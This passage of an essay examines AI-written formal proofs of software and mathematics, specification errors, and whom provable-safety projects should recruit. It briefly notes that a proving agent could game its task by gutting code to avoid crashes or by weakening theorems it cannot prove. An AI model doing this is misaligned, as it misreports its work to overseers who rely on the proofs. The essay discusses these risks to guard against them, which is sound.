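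Until August 2026, Lean couldn't prove much about floating-point numbers, because its operations on them had no definitions that proofs could use. Its developers have now added those definitions, so Lean can prove that 0.1 + 0.2 doesn't equal 0.3 in 64-bit arithmetic. They leave it to others to build a full library from them. The new definitions cover 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, but large AI models often use shorter formats.

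### Proofs about the inside of a transformer

A more ambitious approach is to prove something about a trained model by understanding how it works. Jason Gross and co-authors tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest number from a short list, then proved lower bounds on how often each model is right.

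There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this soon becomes impossible for longer lists. A shorter proof can use the fact that the model attends most to the largest number and then copies it. The proof can bound how strongly each number draws attention away from each smaller one, which involves only 64 × 63 / 2, or 2,016, pairs. It must assume that the remaining errors all combine in the worst way, so it guarantees a lower accuracy. Gross and co-authors compared 102 such proof strategies. They found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and that a more faithful understanding gave better bounds.

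Dougherty regards this as close to a negative result. The computation the proofs needed grew only slightly more slowly than the cube of the model's width, even for a toy task. With cubic growth, a model 500 times as wide would need about 125 million times as much computation. A modern AI chip could probably manage that for a single layer, so the growth in computation alone doesn't seem to rule out the method. The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem, and Gross and co-authors identify compounding errors as a central difficulty. If each of 40 layers made a bound 10 percent looser, the final bound would be about 45 times too loose. Also, nobody understands a large language model nearly as well as these researchers understood the model they studied.

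In late 2024, Chun Hei Yip, Gross and others extended the approach to a type of layer that the first models lacked, in a small network trained to do modular addition. This addressed one of the technical obstacles but doesn't show that the method would work on a large model. Dougherty's conclusion that people should verify what an AI system produces rather than the system itself still looks right for the next few years.

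### Who learns these skills

Mathlib's contributors use type theory every day, but few of them learn to implement it. Avoiding a diamond in a library takes different knowledge from proving that every type has a counterpart in set theory. Mathlib can still lead people into this work, as the exceptional case of Mario Carneiro shows. Carneiro started Mathlib with Johannes Hölzl in 2017, later developed the set-theoretic model on which con-leche's proof is based, and is also verifying another Lean checker, lean4lean.

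People who verify programs are more likely to know about compilers. They would understand why a correct algorithm can still go wrong when it runs, and how to prove that a Rust program follows a design written in Lean. They learn less about solvers than one might expect. Dafny and Verus users learn to supply the facts a solver needs, but the mistake in cvc5 was inside an algorithm that few users ever see. De Moura, who created Z3 and Lean, is one of the few people known for building both a solver and a proof assistant.

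Neither community teaches much numerical analysis, the study of how errors build up in computer arithmetic, so a project that wants to use neural certificates will probably have to hire for it separately. The need is less urgent for ordinary proofs, because the existing Lean kernels are free to use. There, the project would do better to spend its money on people who can read definitions critically, which no kernel does.

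## The skills that verified AI-written code calls for

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents such proofs as a defence against AI systems that can easily find and exploit bugs. The libraries already existed, but the proofs are about compiled programs, so the same method would work on AI-written code. The project is also good evidence about which parts of the work people still have to do.

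### Turning a test into a theorem

Many open-source projects test their code by fuzzing, running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. The developers write a short program, called a fuzz harness, that passes the generated bytes to the library. A harness for a compression library might compress the bytes, decompress the result, and deliberately crash if the output differs from the original bytes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such harnesses continuously.

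However long a fuzzer runs, it tries only a tiny share of the possible inputs. The number of different inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. Anthropic and Theorem wanted a proof that covers all of them. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the method works:

1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor with a fairly simple instruction set. It adds checks that make the program crash if it misuses memory or does something that the C language leaves undefined.
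2. A tool combines this program with a formal model of a RISC-V processor and a Linux process. It then generates the theorem that, for every input under 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion.
3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool generates a new theorem about the patched program, and the agent proves that one instead.

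The added checks turn silent errors into crashes. If a function reads one byte past the end of an array, an ordinary program will often keep running with whatever that byte contains, but a program with the checks crashes. A theorem that the checked program never crashes therefore also rules out many memory errors.

An agent that can patch the library might prevent crashes the easiest way, by making the code do almost nothing. Anthropic and Theorem penalize patches, give the agent extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audit every patch.

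All three parts of the guaranteed safe AI plan appear here on a small scale. The model of the processor and Linux is the world model, the harness provides the specification, and Rocq's kernel is the verifier.

### What Claude proved

The work took a few weeks and covered 239 harnesses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A typical proof has about 600,000 lines and covers a program of about 18,000 instructions, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

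cJSON, a library that reads and writes JSON data, has about 4,000 lines of code, so a proof of typical length would have about 150 lines per line of C, compared with 23 for seL4. The comparison is rough because Claude's proofs are about machine code and also cover the parts of the standard C library that each program uses.

The length of the proofs may not matter much, since nobody has to read them. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, gives two reasons why a proof's contents can still matter: someone has to adapt the proof when the code changes, and checking a very complicated proof can use vast amounts of memory. Langley suggests that with enough automation, programmers may need to worry much less about structuring proofs for later changes. Proof engineering is the skill that seL4's team shared most closely with Mathlib's contributors, so AI may be reducing the value of the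 skill that carries over best from formalizing mathematics to verifying software.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Others appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to reach. Claude separately proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib meets the published standard for that format, which is a much stronger result than proving that it doesn't crash.

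The project also produced a new interpreter, written in Rust, for part of the Python language. Verus checked a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard version of Python, behaves, which closed the spec-implementation gap. That description could itself be wrong, so the team used ordinary testing to measure part of the world-spec gap, running more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both CPython and the new interpreter. The two agreed on 99.95 percent of the programs, leaving about 850 disagreements, which OpenNET reports were known edge cases.

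The main proofs apply only to single-threaded programs that contain all their library code in one file, and they assume that the hardware behaves normally. Most people run these libraries on processors other than RISC-V, where compilers produce different instructions, and link them to a different C library. The proofs don't carry over to those programs, but the bug fixes can because they change the source code.

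### What people supplied

Claude wrote the proofs, but several other parts of the project depend on human judgement:

| Contribution | What could go wrong | Closest craft |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the processor and Linux | The proof may not apply to real machines | Machine semantics, as in the verification of seL4 |
| Program logic | Proofs may become too long or too hard to find | Separation logic |
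| Theorem statements, including the harnesses | The theorem may leave out important behaviour | Writing contracts, plus knowledge of the library |
| Review of patches | A patch may remove something that users need | Ordinary software engineering |

A mistake in the program logic is less dangerous than a mistake in the processor model, because Rocq can check the logic against the model but can't check the model against a real processor.

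Formal models sometimes contain mistakes. In September 2026, a team that used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard formal model of RISC-V. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that the proof took 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Because xv6 can run on several processor cores at once, the team also had to model the order in which one core's changes to memory become visible to another. Few people outside processor design and systems verification would know how to start building such a model.

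Lim and colleagues note that nobody wrote a specification by hand for this project, because the tool generated each one from an existing harness. But the libraries' developers had written those harnesses, probably without thinking of them as specifications. They could do this without knowing Rocq, as long as they knew what their library was supposed to do.

In other recent projects, people took a more direct part in writing the specifications. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes another attempt to verify Signal, besides Signal Shot, in which Google DeepMind's agents proved key security properties of Signal's reference implementation, in machine code for ARM processors. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents worked on the proofs without human guidance. The proofs have about 6.5 million lines of Lean and rest on only about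 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor semantics. Someone still has to judge whether those trusted lines are right, and there are three times as many of them as there are lines of C code in seL4.

*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in a smaller project, which verified memory safety for parts of liblzma, a compression library. Over 1,595 sessions, agents built the proofs and made revisions that people had approved, while people kept authority over the models and specifications.

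If AI does this part too, its model of the code may leave out a behaviour, and then no proof about the model will reveal a bug in that behaviour. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize another Anthropic product in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for Runtime Verification, consider this an excellent way to find bugs but point out that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct.

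Most of this work uses little of Mathlib's mathematics, but cryptography is an exception. Some of the Signal proofs are computational, meaning they bound the chance that an attacker with realistic computing power succeeds. A Mathlib contributor who knows probability theory could likely help with these proofs sooner than with a model of a processor.

### Ordinary processors and new programs

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to bring such proofs to x86 processors, which are used in most servers and many laptops. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 built a Lean model of a Linux process on a 64-bit x86 processor. They then proved a security property of a complete program that uses glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Anthropic and Theorem had used musl, a simpler C library.

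Before a simple C program's own code starts, glibc on x86 tends to run about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V. Start-up includes comparing two pieces of text, for example. The musl function for this has 14 instructions and four branches. The version that glibc used on Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because its developers optimized it for speed.

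Zellic's theorem allows the program to crash during start-up. It also assumes that the program runs on one specific processor, that Linux never refuses certain memory requests, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. Even so, the project went from its start in mid-September to a published proof by 30 October. The plan was to combine frontier AI models with guidance from human experts. If a small team can build a usable x86 model in about six weeks, the supply of such experts may limit progress less than it once did. Other projects can reuse the x86 model, so each new program mainly needs its own theorem statement and proof.

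Ten AI agents took the opposite approach with lean-zip, the verified Lean version of zlib. They wrote it as a new program, and their proof is about its Lean code. The proof therefore didn't cover Lean's runtime, which contained the memory error described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. A proof about the compiled program would have had to cover the runtime too and would probably have exposed the error, but it would also have been much longer.

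De Moura argues that proofs can make AI coding faster as well as safer. Without a proof, someone has to find out whether each change has broken anything, and people read code far more slowly than AI writes it. With a proof, an agent can try a risky optimization, repair the proof and use the kernel to check that the program still meets its specification. SampCert's fast samplers are a small example from before AI did most of the proving. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) makes the related business argument that once writing programs is very fast, all further gains will come from ensuring that they are correct. But people still have to review any behaviour that the specification doesn't cover.

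ARIA has a £20 million call for verified components that red teams (hired attackers) will test. HACMS tested its quadcopter and helicopter similarly. Good attackers will look for whatever the theorem leaves out, such as a mistake in the hardware model, so these tests need security specialists who think differently from the people who wrote the proof.

### The case for recruiting software verifiers

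These projects support an argument about whom provable-safety projects should hire:

1. AI-written software will run critical systems, such as power grids and hospitals.
2. AI also makes flaws in software cheap to find and exploit, so testing and patching won't be enough to protect those systems.
3. Machine-checked proofs can remove whole classes of flaw.
4. AI can write most of the proofs, but people have to supply and check the models and specifications.
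5. Software verifiers already know how to do this.
6. Therefore, software verifiers are the people to recruit.

AI-written software makes the problem more urgent, partly because, as Gavran observes, it leaves programmers with gaps in their understanding of their own programs. But the argument doesn't depend on it, because most of the software that runs critical systems today was never built to withstand attackers with AI.

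It's less certain that patching will fail. Defenders can use the same AI to find bugs, and Claude found hundreds in this project alone. But an attacker may need only one serious flaw that defenders haven't fixed. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by Galois, a company that works on formal methods, argues that if AI can automate proofs, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next vulnerability. This seems right for small, important components. For a program with millions of lines that changes every day, patching will probably remain the main defence for some time.

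Software verifiers have only some of the skills this work needs. They know how to model processors and reason about memory, and they have practice writing contracts, but they may not know what a hospital's software is supposed to do. In Anthropic and Theorem's project, that kind of knowledge came from the libraries' developers. Software verifiers are therefore the right people to lead this work, but they would need to work with people who know the particular system.

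The number of verifiers a project needs also depends on how many systems each can cover. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* recommends that philanthropists try to increase both the number of experts and the number of critical systems each expert can secure. Among other things, it proposes an international fellowship to train people quickly in formal methods for AI safety. AI has probably done more to increase the number of systems each expert can secure than any fellowship could, since Claude covered 123 libraries in weeks. But that makes each additional expert more valuable, because one person can now secure many more systems.

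Secure infrastructure would protect people from criminals who use AI and from an AI system that tries to break into computers for its own purposes, but it wouldn't stop either from persuading an employee to hand over a password.

### Leaks that a proof can miss

Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. An attacker who can measure its running time can work out each letter separately, which takes at most 26 · 8 = 208 guesses instead of up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion. Security researchers call such a leak a side channel. The program never crashes or misuses memory, so a theorem like those Claude proved would still be true of it.

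Proofs like those for HACL* can rule out many timing leaks. Machine code is a good level for such proofs, because a compiler can turn safe source code into instructions whose timing depends on a secret. But the processor model has to include whatever the attacker can measure. A model that describes only the result of each instruction leaves out timing and power use. Side channels are therefore a reason to hire people who understand hardware and to be modest about what any existing proof guarantees.

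### How much "no crash" covers

Many serious flaws never cause a crash. A hospital's program can let any patient read every other patient's records without causing a memory error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such flaws as conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and reports that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tested four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. So a project may be able to catch some of these flaws without a formal specification, but it won't know how many remain.

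Even for memory errors, a harness may cover little of the library. Lim and colleagues give the example of a library that reads data in pieces. Its read function should never go past the end of the data, but it mistakenly compares the requested length with the total size instead of the amount that remains. The harness reads only once, from the beginning, so it never crashes and the theorem about it is true. But if another program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte file and then asks for 40 more, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end.

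This is a common limitation. Across 29 of the libraries Claude worked on, the harness calls an average of 22 percent of the library's functions. For cJSON, it calls 6.5 percent.

Lim and colleagues propose a harness that treats its input as a list of operations, such as "open", "read" and "close". It skips any operation that the library's rules forbid at that point, such as reading a file that isn't open. Every input then represents a legal way to use the library, so a proof about all inputs covers every legal sequence the harness can produce. Lim and colleagues used AI agents and light manual review to build such harnesses for the 29 libraries, raising average coverage to 89 percent.

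They have left the proofs as a challenge for others. A proof can no longer follow one fixed sequence of calls, so it needs a loop invariant that describes the library's state after any legal sequence. In the example, the invariant is that the current position never exceeds the size of the data. The faulty read violates this invariant, so an attempted proof would uncover the bug. Anyone who has verified a binary search in Dafny would recognize this task, although it's much harder for a large library in machine code.

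The encryption libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS were too big for this approach. Each has more than 2,000 functions, and Lim and colleagues decided that nobody could properly review a harness of that size. This is a serious obstacle, because a flaw in a library like these can affect many other programs.

The Signal proofs partly answer this objection. They go far beyond crashes, covering what an attacker can learn and whom an attacker can impersonate, but they needed far more specification than a fuzz harness contains. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is formally verified, because people use the phrase for so many different things. A buyer should ask which property someone proved, of which program, and on what model.

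### Whether companies will do it anyway

If verification is becoming cheap and valuable, companies may pay for it without help from anyone who works on AI safety, and several have already started. Fonseca reports that Harmonic has used its prover Aristotle to fix bugs in a C library for arithmetic on large numbers, and to prove that a faster version gives the same results. SF-Tensor is formalizing the low-level language of NVIDIA's graphics processors so that it can prove programs for those chips correct. A third company, &Truth, plans to prove AI-generated software correct and has recruited Ilya Sergey and Clark Barrett, a computer scientist known for the solver cvc5.

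A safety project that hires someone to verify a popular software library may therefore only be doing what a company would have done a few months later. It may also have to compete with these companies for experts. These are good reasons not to spend charitable money on products whose makers can afford verification and would lose customers without it.

Owners of other systems have weaker incentives to verify them. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* mentions industrial control systems and the software of small banks and hospitals. Their owners may not be able to judge a proof, and much of the harm from a failure often falls on other people. Incentives are also weak for open-source libraries, because many companies benefit from them and each can wait for another to pay for verification.

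A finished proof also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the verified program. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists this as one of three reasons verification is still uncommon, along with cost and a lack of tools. Programs in old languages are especially difficult to verify. COBOL is still widely used, but verifying a COBOL program may first require writing a formal semantics for the language. That would be a good project for a public funder, because it takes rare skills and many organizations could use the result, but no single company has much reason to pay for it.

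## Writing specifications when AI writes the proofs

If Claude can write a 600,000-line proof about an ordinary C library, it may seem pointless to ask whether a provable-safety project should hire people who formalize mathematics or people who verify software. The argument goes like this:

1. AI will do the proving in both crafts.
2. Proving was the scarce skill in both.
3. Therefore, it no longer matters which craft someone comes from.

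The first premise is already close to true. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines. In March 2026, an AI system from the company Math Inc. wrote about as many lines on sphere packing in 24 dimensions, which the company announced about a week after the 8-dimensional case. Claude's proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and about the 123 libraries followed, and then the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a frontier model can check a paper in Lean.

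The second premise is partly true. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world knew how to write proofs like seL4's. As AI takes over that work, Kleppmann expects writing the specification to become the hard part, and considers this progress because writing a specification is "vastly easier and quicker" than writing the proof by hand. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay from Imperial College London, argues instead that a complete specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application.

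Both comparisons can be right, since one is between the specification and the proof and the other is between the specification and the code. seL4's specification was far shorter than its proof, but the proof took years, which gave the team time to find mistakes in the specification. When an AI finishes a proof in a day, nobody has to spend years thinking about the specification.

### A verified program that returns the wrong answer

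Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that finds the largest number in a list, and gets this in Dafny:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) { r >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)
{
  r := 0;
}
```

The predicate `MaxCorrect` is supposed to define what a correct answer is, but it requires only that the answer not be negative. The program always returns 0, so Dafny accepts it. For the list [5, 3, 7], the answer should be 7. A better contract is:

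```dafny
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures r in nums
  ensures forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= r
```

Every line is necessary. Without the first, no program could meet the contract, because an empty list has no largest number. Without the second, the program could return 1,000 for [5, 3, 7], and without the third it could return 5.

The faulty program is based on an example from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), which measured how informative Dafny's approval of AI-written programs is. The paper first reproduced a 2025 method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each of 164 simple tasks, and Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of them. Of the accepted programs, 94.7 percent had no postcondition, only 1.9 percent had one that referred to a predicate or function in the specification,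 and 3.4 percent had some other postcondition, which might still be a good one.

The prompt made this result likely. Its example was a method without a postcondition, followed by test cases written as `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Claude followed the example, so Dafny usually had little to prove except that the program finishes and avoids errors such as reading past the end of an array. About 93 percent of the programs still passed the benchmark's tests, and 77 percent passed a more thorough set. The experiment therefore shows little about Claude's ability to write code or specifications, but it is strong evidence that Dafny can accept a high share of programs while proving very little about them.

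The researchers' own system is stricter and rejects a program unless at least one postcondition refers to a predicate or function in a separate specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5 percent) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) still failed hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues say they can't tell how many of these failures came from bad specifications, because the translation into Rust or the tests could also be at fault. They also note that their rule can't detect a predicate that is always true, and that it rejects some good postconditions. The program that always returns 0 would satisfy the rule, because its postcondition mentions `MaxCorrect`.

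A more direct test is to run the postcondition itself. Post2Exe turns a postcondition into executable code, then tests whether it accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. For the input [5, 3, 7], it could try the output 0, which `MaxCorrect` wrongly accepts. Vempaty and colleagues applied Post2Exe, along with a check on preconditions, to 1,316 verified programs whose code had passed hidden tests. The specifications of only 535, or 41 percent, passed every check. If an AI later edits the code, a weak specification won't stop the edit from breaking something.

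### A checked theorem that nobody meant to state

Mathematicians have the same problem. In November 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle proved a Lean version of Problem 124, one of the many questions the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. The same day, in the Lean community chat *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Buzzard asked for someone who knew Erdős's problems to confirm that the formal statement was right "before everyone goes crazy".

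Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who had run Aristotle, believed that the statement was faithful to the problem as given on a website of Erdős problems. But Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, as Terence Tao explains in a comment quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. Without it, the problem follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. According to the criterion, if an increasing, infinite sequence of whole numbers starts with 1 and no term exceeds the sum of all earlier terms by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of different terms of the sequence. The powers of 2 are one such sequence. Nobody had noticed that the problem was this easy until Aristotle solved it.

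*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) calls this a misformalization, but the flaw was in Erdős's own wording, so comparing the Lean code with his text would not have revealed it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems in Lean, therefore separates mathematical errors in the source from translation errors, such as forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include 0. Catching an error in the source takes someone who knows what the author was trying to ask.

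Errors in translation can be very small. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The following theorem looks like most of it:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem looks_like_goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 6 ≤ n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ (p + q) - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exist". The theorem should end with p + q = n, but it ends with (p + q) − n = 0. These would mean the same thing for integers. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 work for every n from 6 upwards. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) presents a statement deliberately built with this kind of flaw, and all six kernels that checked the proof accepted it. Trying n = 20 reveals the mistake, since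 3 + 3 isn't 20. A careful reader might also notice that the proof never uses the assumption that n is even.

AI translators sometimes make mistakes that hide mistakes in the original text. *FaithformBench* (Cornish et al., 2026) tested translators on deliberately wrong steps, such as "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The right answer is 9 · 5 = 45. One specialized translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumptions contradict each other and anything follows from them, including the wrong answer. All the specialized translators often silently corrected errors in this way, while general-purpose models did so much less.

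*LeanSide* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%) but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones (2%), so it was less reliable for the steps the system is meant to catch.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The result concerns the worst case, so AI could still translate nearly all real theorems correctly. But it suggests that nobody will build a kernel for translation as reliable as a kernel for proofs.

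### How each craft catches bad specifications

Mathematicians rely mostly on expert readers and a shared library. If Mathlib's definition of a prime number were wrong, somebody would probably have failed to prove a familiar fact about primes long ago. When a theorem is stated entirely with such definitions, a reader may need to check only a few lines. But Mathlib doesn't yet define everything, and Buzzard mentions on Xena that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

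Definitions get this kind of testing only if people use them. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, worry that AI will produce libraries that nobody uses. They describe how mathematicians formalizing the 8-dimensional sphere-packing proof tried to clean up Math Inc.'s code for it, but found it easier to throw the code away and start again, still with a lot of help from AI.

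Most software specifications describe a single product, so they don't get tested by reuse. Software engineers have to find out what the product's users want. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses its title as the term for turning people's informal wishes into specifications that a machine can check. For example, "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean returning [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. Only the user knows which is right, so Lahiri considers checking specifications the main bottleneck.

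Tests can help check a specification before anyone has written the program. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts correct outputs and complete if it rejects wrong ones, which is a different sense of "sound" from the one used for proof checkers. Lahiri's example is a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It requires every element of the result to be in both lists, and no element to appear twice.

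Suppose the lists are [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], so the right result is [2, 3]. The specification accepts this, so it passes the test for soundness. To test completeness, we can change the result in four ways:

| Wrong result | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3, 5] | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | rejects | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [] | accepts | rejects |

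The original catches only half of the mistakes. The corrected version also requires every shared element to appear in the result. An automated check found this flaw, which the experts had missed, along with several other labelling errors. But the method depends on the quality of its tests, and the wrong results they use need to resemble mistakes that people and AIs make.

Tests can also be used to find out what users want. TiCoder looks for inputs on which an AI's candidate programs give different outputs, then shows the user a possible output to accept or reject. If the task is to find the elements two lists share, the user might see [2, 2] as the result for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. If the user rejects it, TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent with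 TiCoder. The developers didn't have to read any formal logic, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems.

Mathematicians and people who verify software could borrow from each other. A mathematician can try a formal conjecture on small numbers, as with n = 20. Someone verifying software can prove simple lemmas about a specification, as Mathlib's contributors do for a definition. For the maximum, one lemma could be that the maximum of a one-element list is that element. Nobody could prove this from `r >= 0`, so trying would expose the mistake.

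When AI can write proofs easily, it also becomes practical to test specifications by trying to break them. A reviewer can ask one AI to write the most useless program that meets a specification, and another to prove that the specification's assumptions contradict each other. The first would write a program that always returns 0, and the second would catch the impossible assumption 3^x = 5. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* points out that AI provers are already good at finding such errors, sometimes by accident. If they find none, the specification may still be wrong.

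### Modelling as the new bottleneck

Before proving anything about a program, someone has to decide how to describe it and which of its properties matter. Tolmach and Klaus think this is now the bottleneck. Their example is a queue that several threads use at once. Someone has to decide whether to prove that it never misuses memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that one stuck thread can't block the others. They also have to decide whether the description should account for the computer running out of memory. A prover can't make these choices, and a valid proof isn't useful if it proves the wrong property.

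A description of a program can look professional and still be wrong. Researchers asked Claude to describe the code in etcd, a widely used database, that keeps copies of its data in agreement. Claude produced essentially the specification from the appendix of a well-known paper on Raft, the underlying algorithm. The specification passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

In another case, a model of the program ZooKeeper stored votes in a set, so when a server switched its vote from A to B, the model kept both votes. The real program replaces the old vote with the new one. Across the leading language models tested, such descriptions almost always had valid syntax but matched the real code only about 46 percent of the time.

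Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a proof assistant with a mechanical tool, because correcting a mistake in one of the tool's rules fixes every translation that uses the rule. An easier check is to run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare their outputs. Software verifiers are familiar with both methods, but neither works for a model of a physical system, which has to match measurements instead of code.

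de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, expects specification to become "the core engineering discipline". He suggests a shortcut, which is to use a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and have an AI prove that a fast program gives the same results. For the maximum, the slow program could sort the list and take the last element. This works well for compression, cryptography and other tasks that have a simple definition. It helps less with a program that decides who may see a patient's records, because there the difficulty is knowing what the rules should be.

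De Moura's example shows why people should read preconditions. In February 2026, the theorem about the AI-written version of zlib applied only to data smaller than one gibibyte (about a billion bytes). The AI had chosen this limit to make the proof easier, and de Moura thought a human engineer would have removed it. By June, Lean's developers (2026) were presenting a version that lets the user set the maximum size.

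De Moura also writes that verifying software "is mathematics". This fairly describes the proving, which AI increasingly does, but it is less true of the specifications. Mathematicians can usually look up the definitions they need, such as that of a prime number, but someone specifying software for a particular hospital can't look up what that hospital needs.

### Who reviews the specification

Human attention may now be scarcer than proofs. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) return to an argument they made with Alan Perlis in 1979, that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and using it. They call OpenAI's 722 manuscripts "industrial pollution" because mathematicians can't digest them all. The argument is weaker for software, because a proof that a library never misuses memory can protect people even if nobody reads it.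 But somebody still has to read the theorem it proves, and AI can now produce theorems much faster than people can read them.

ARIA is funding tools for writing specifications. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She wants tools that help people say what they want, including when several people each know part of the answer. She also wants the tools to show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The goal is to let a small team audit the work of a much larger group of AI agents.

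The insulin pump from the beginning shows how such a tool might work. Its specification allows at most 10 units in any hour. If the formal version counts each clock hour separately, the pump may deliver 10 units at 1:59 and another 10 at 2:01. A logician reading the formula might not know that 20 units in two minutes could kill someone. A tool could find this schedule and show it to a doctor, who would see the danger without reading any logic.

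Some disagreements about specifications come from different values rather than mistakes. Patients and hospitals, for instance, may accept different levels of risk. De Moura notes that a specification for a voting system or a medical device encodes values, and that making it public lets people see and contest them. ARIA wants research on how to combine the preferences of the people a system affects, drawing on economics and voting theory. Neither formalizing mathematics nor verifying software prepares people for this work.

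### Whether AI will write the specifications too

A defender of the automation argument could reply that AI will soon write good specifications too. It can already write useful ones. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught about one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed. Those models are old, and newer ones would probably do better.

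Progress on proofs doesn't guarantee equal progress on specifications. A kernel rejects every invalid proof, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts without a person checking them. No such check exists for whether a specification matches what somebody meant. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent that got 89.5 percent of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean but translated only 60.5 percent faithfully. In a study of specifications for Verus, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Rewarding an agent for finished proofs can also encourage it to weaken a theorem it can't prove.

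AI will probably write the first draft of most specifications within a few years, and find many of the mistakes. People will still have to decide what they want and recognize when a specification doesn't match it. Automation does make skill at writing proofs matter much less than it did, but a person's background still matters because it affects which mistakes they notice. Someone who has worked on Mathlib is more likely to question a definition, and someone who verifies software is more likely to ask what happens when a list is empty or a sum overflows.

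### Career advice in 2021 and now

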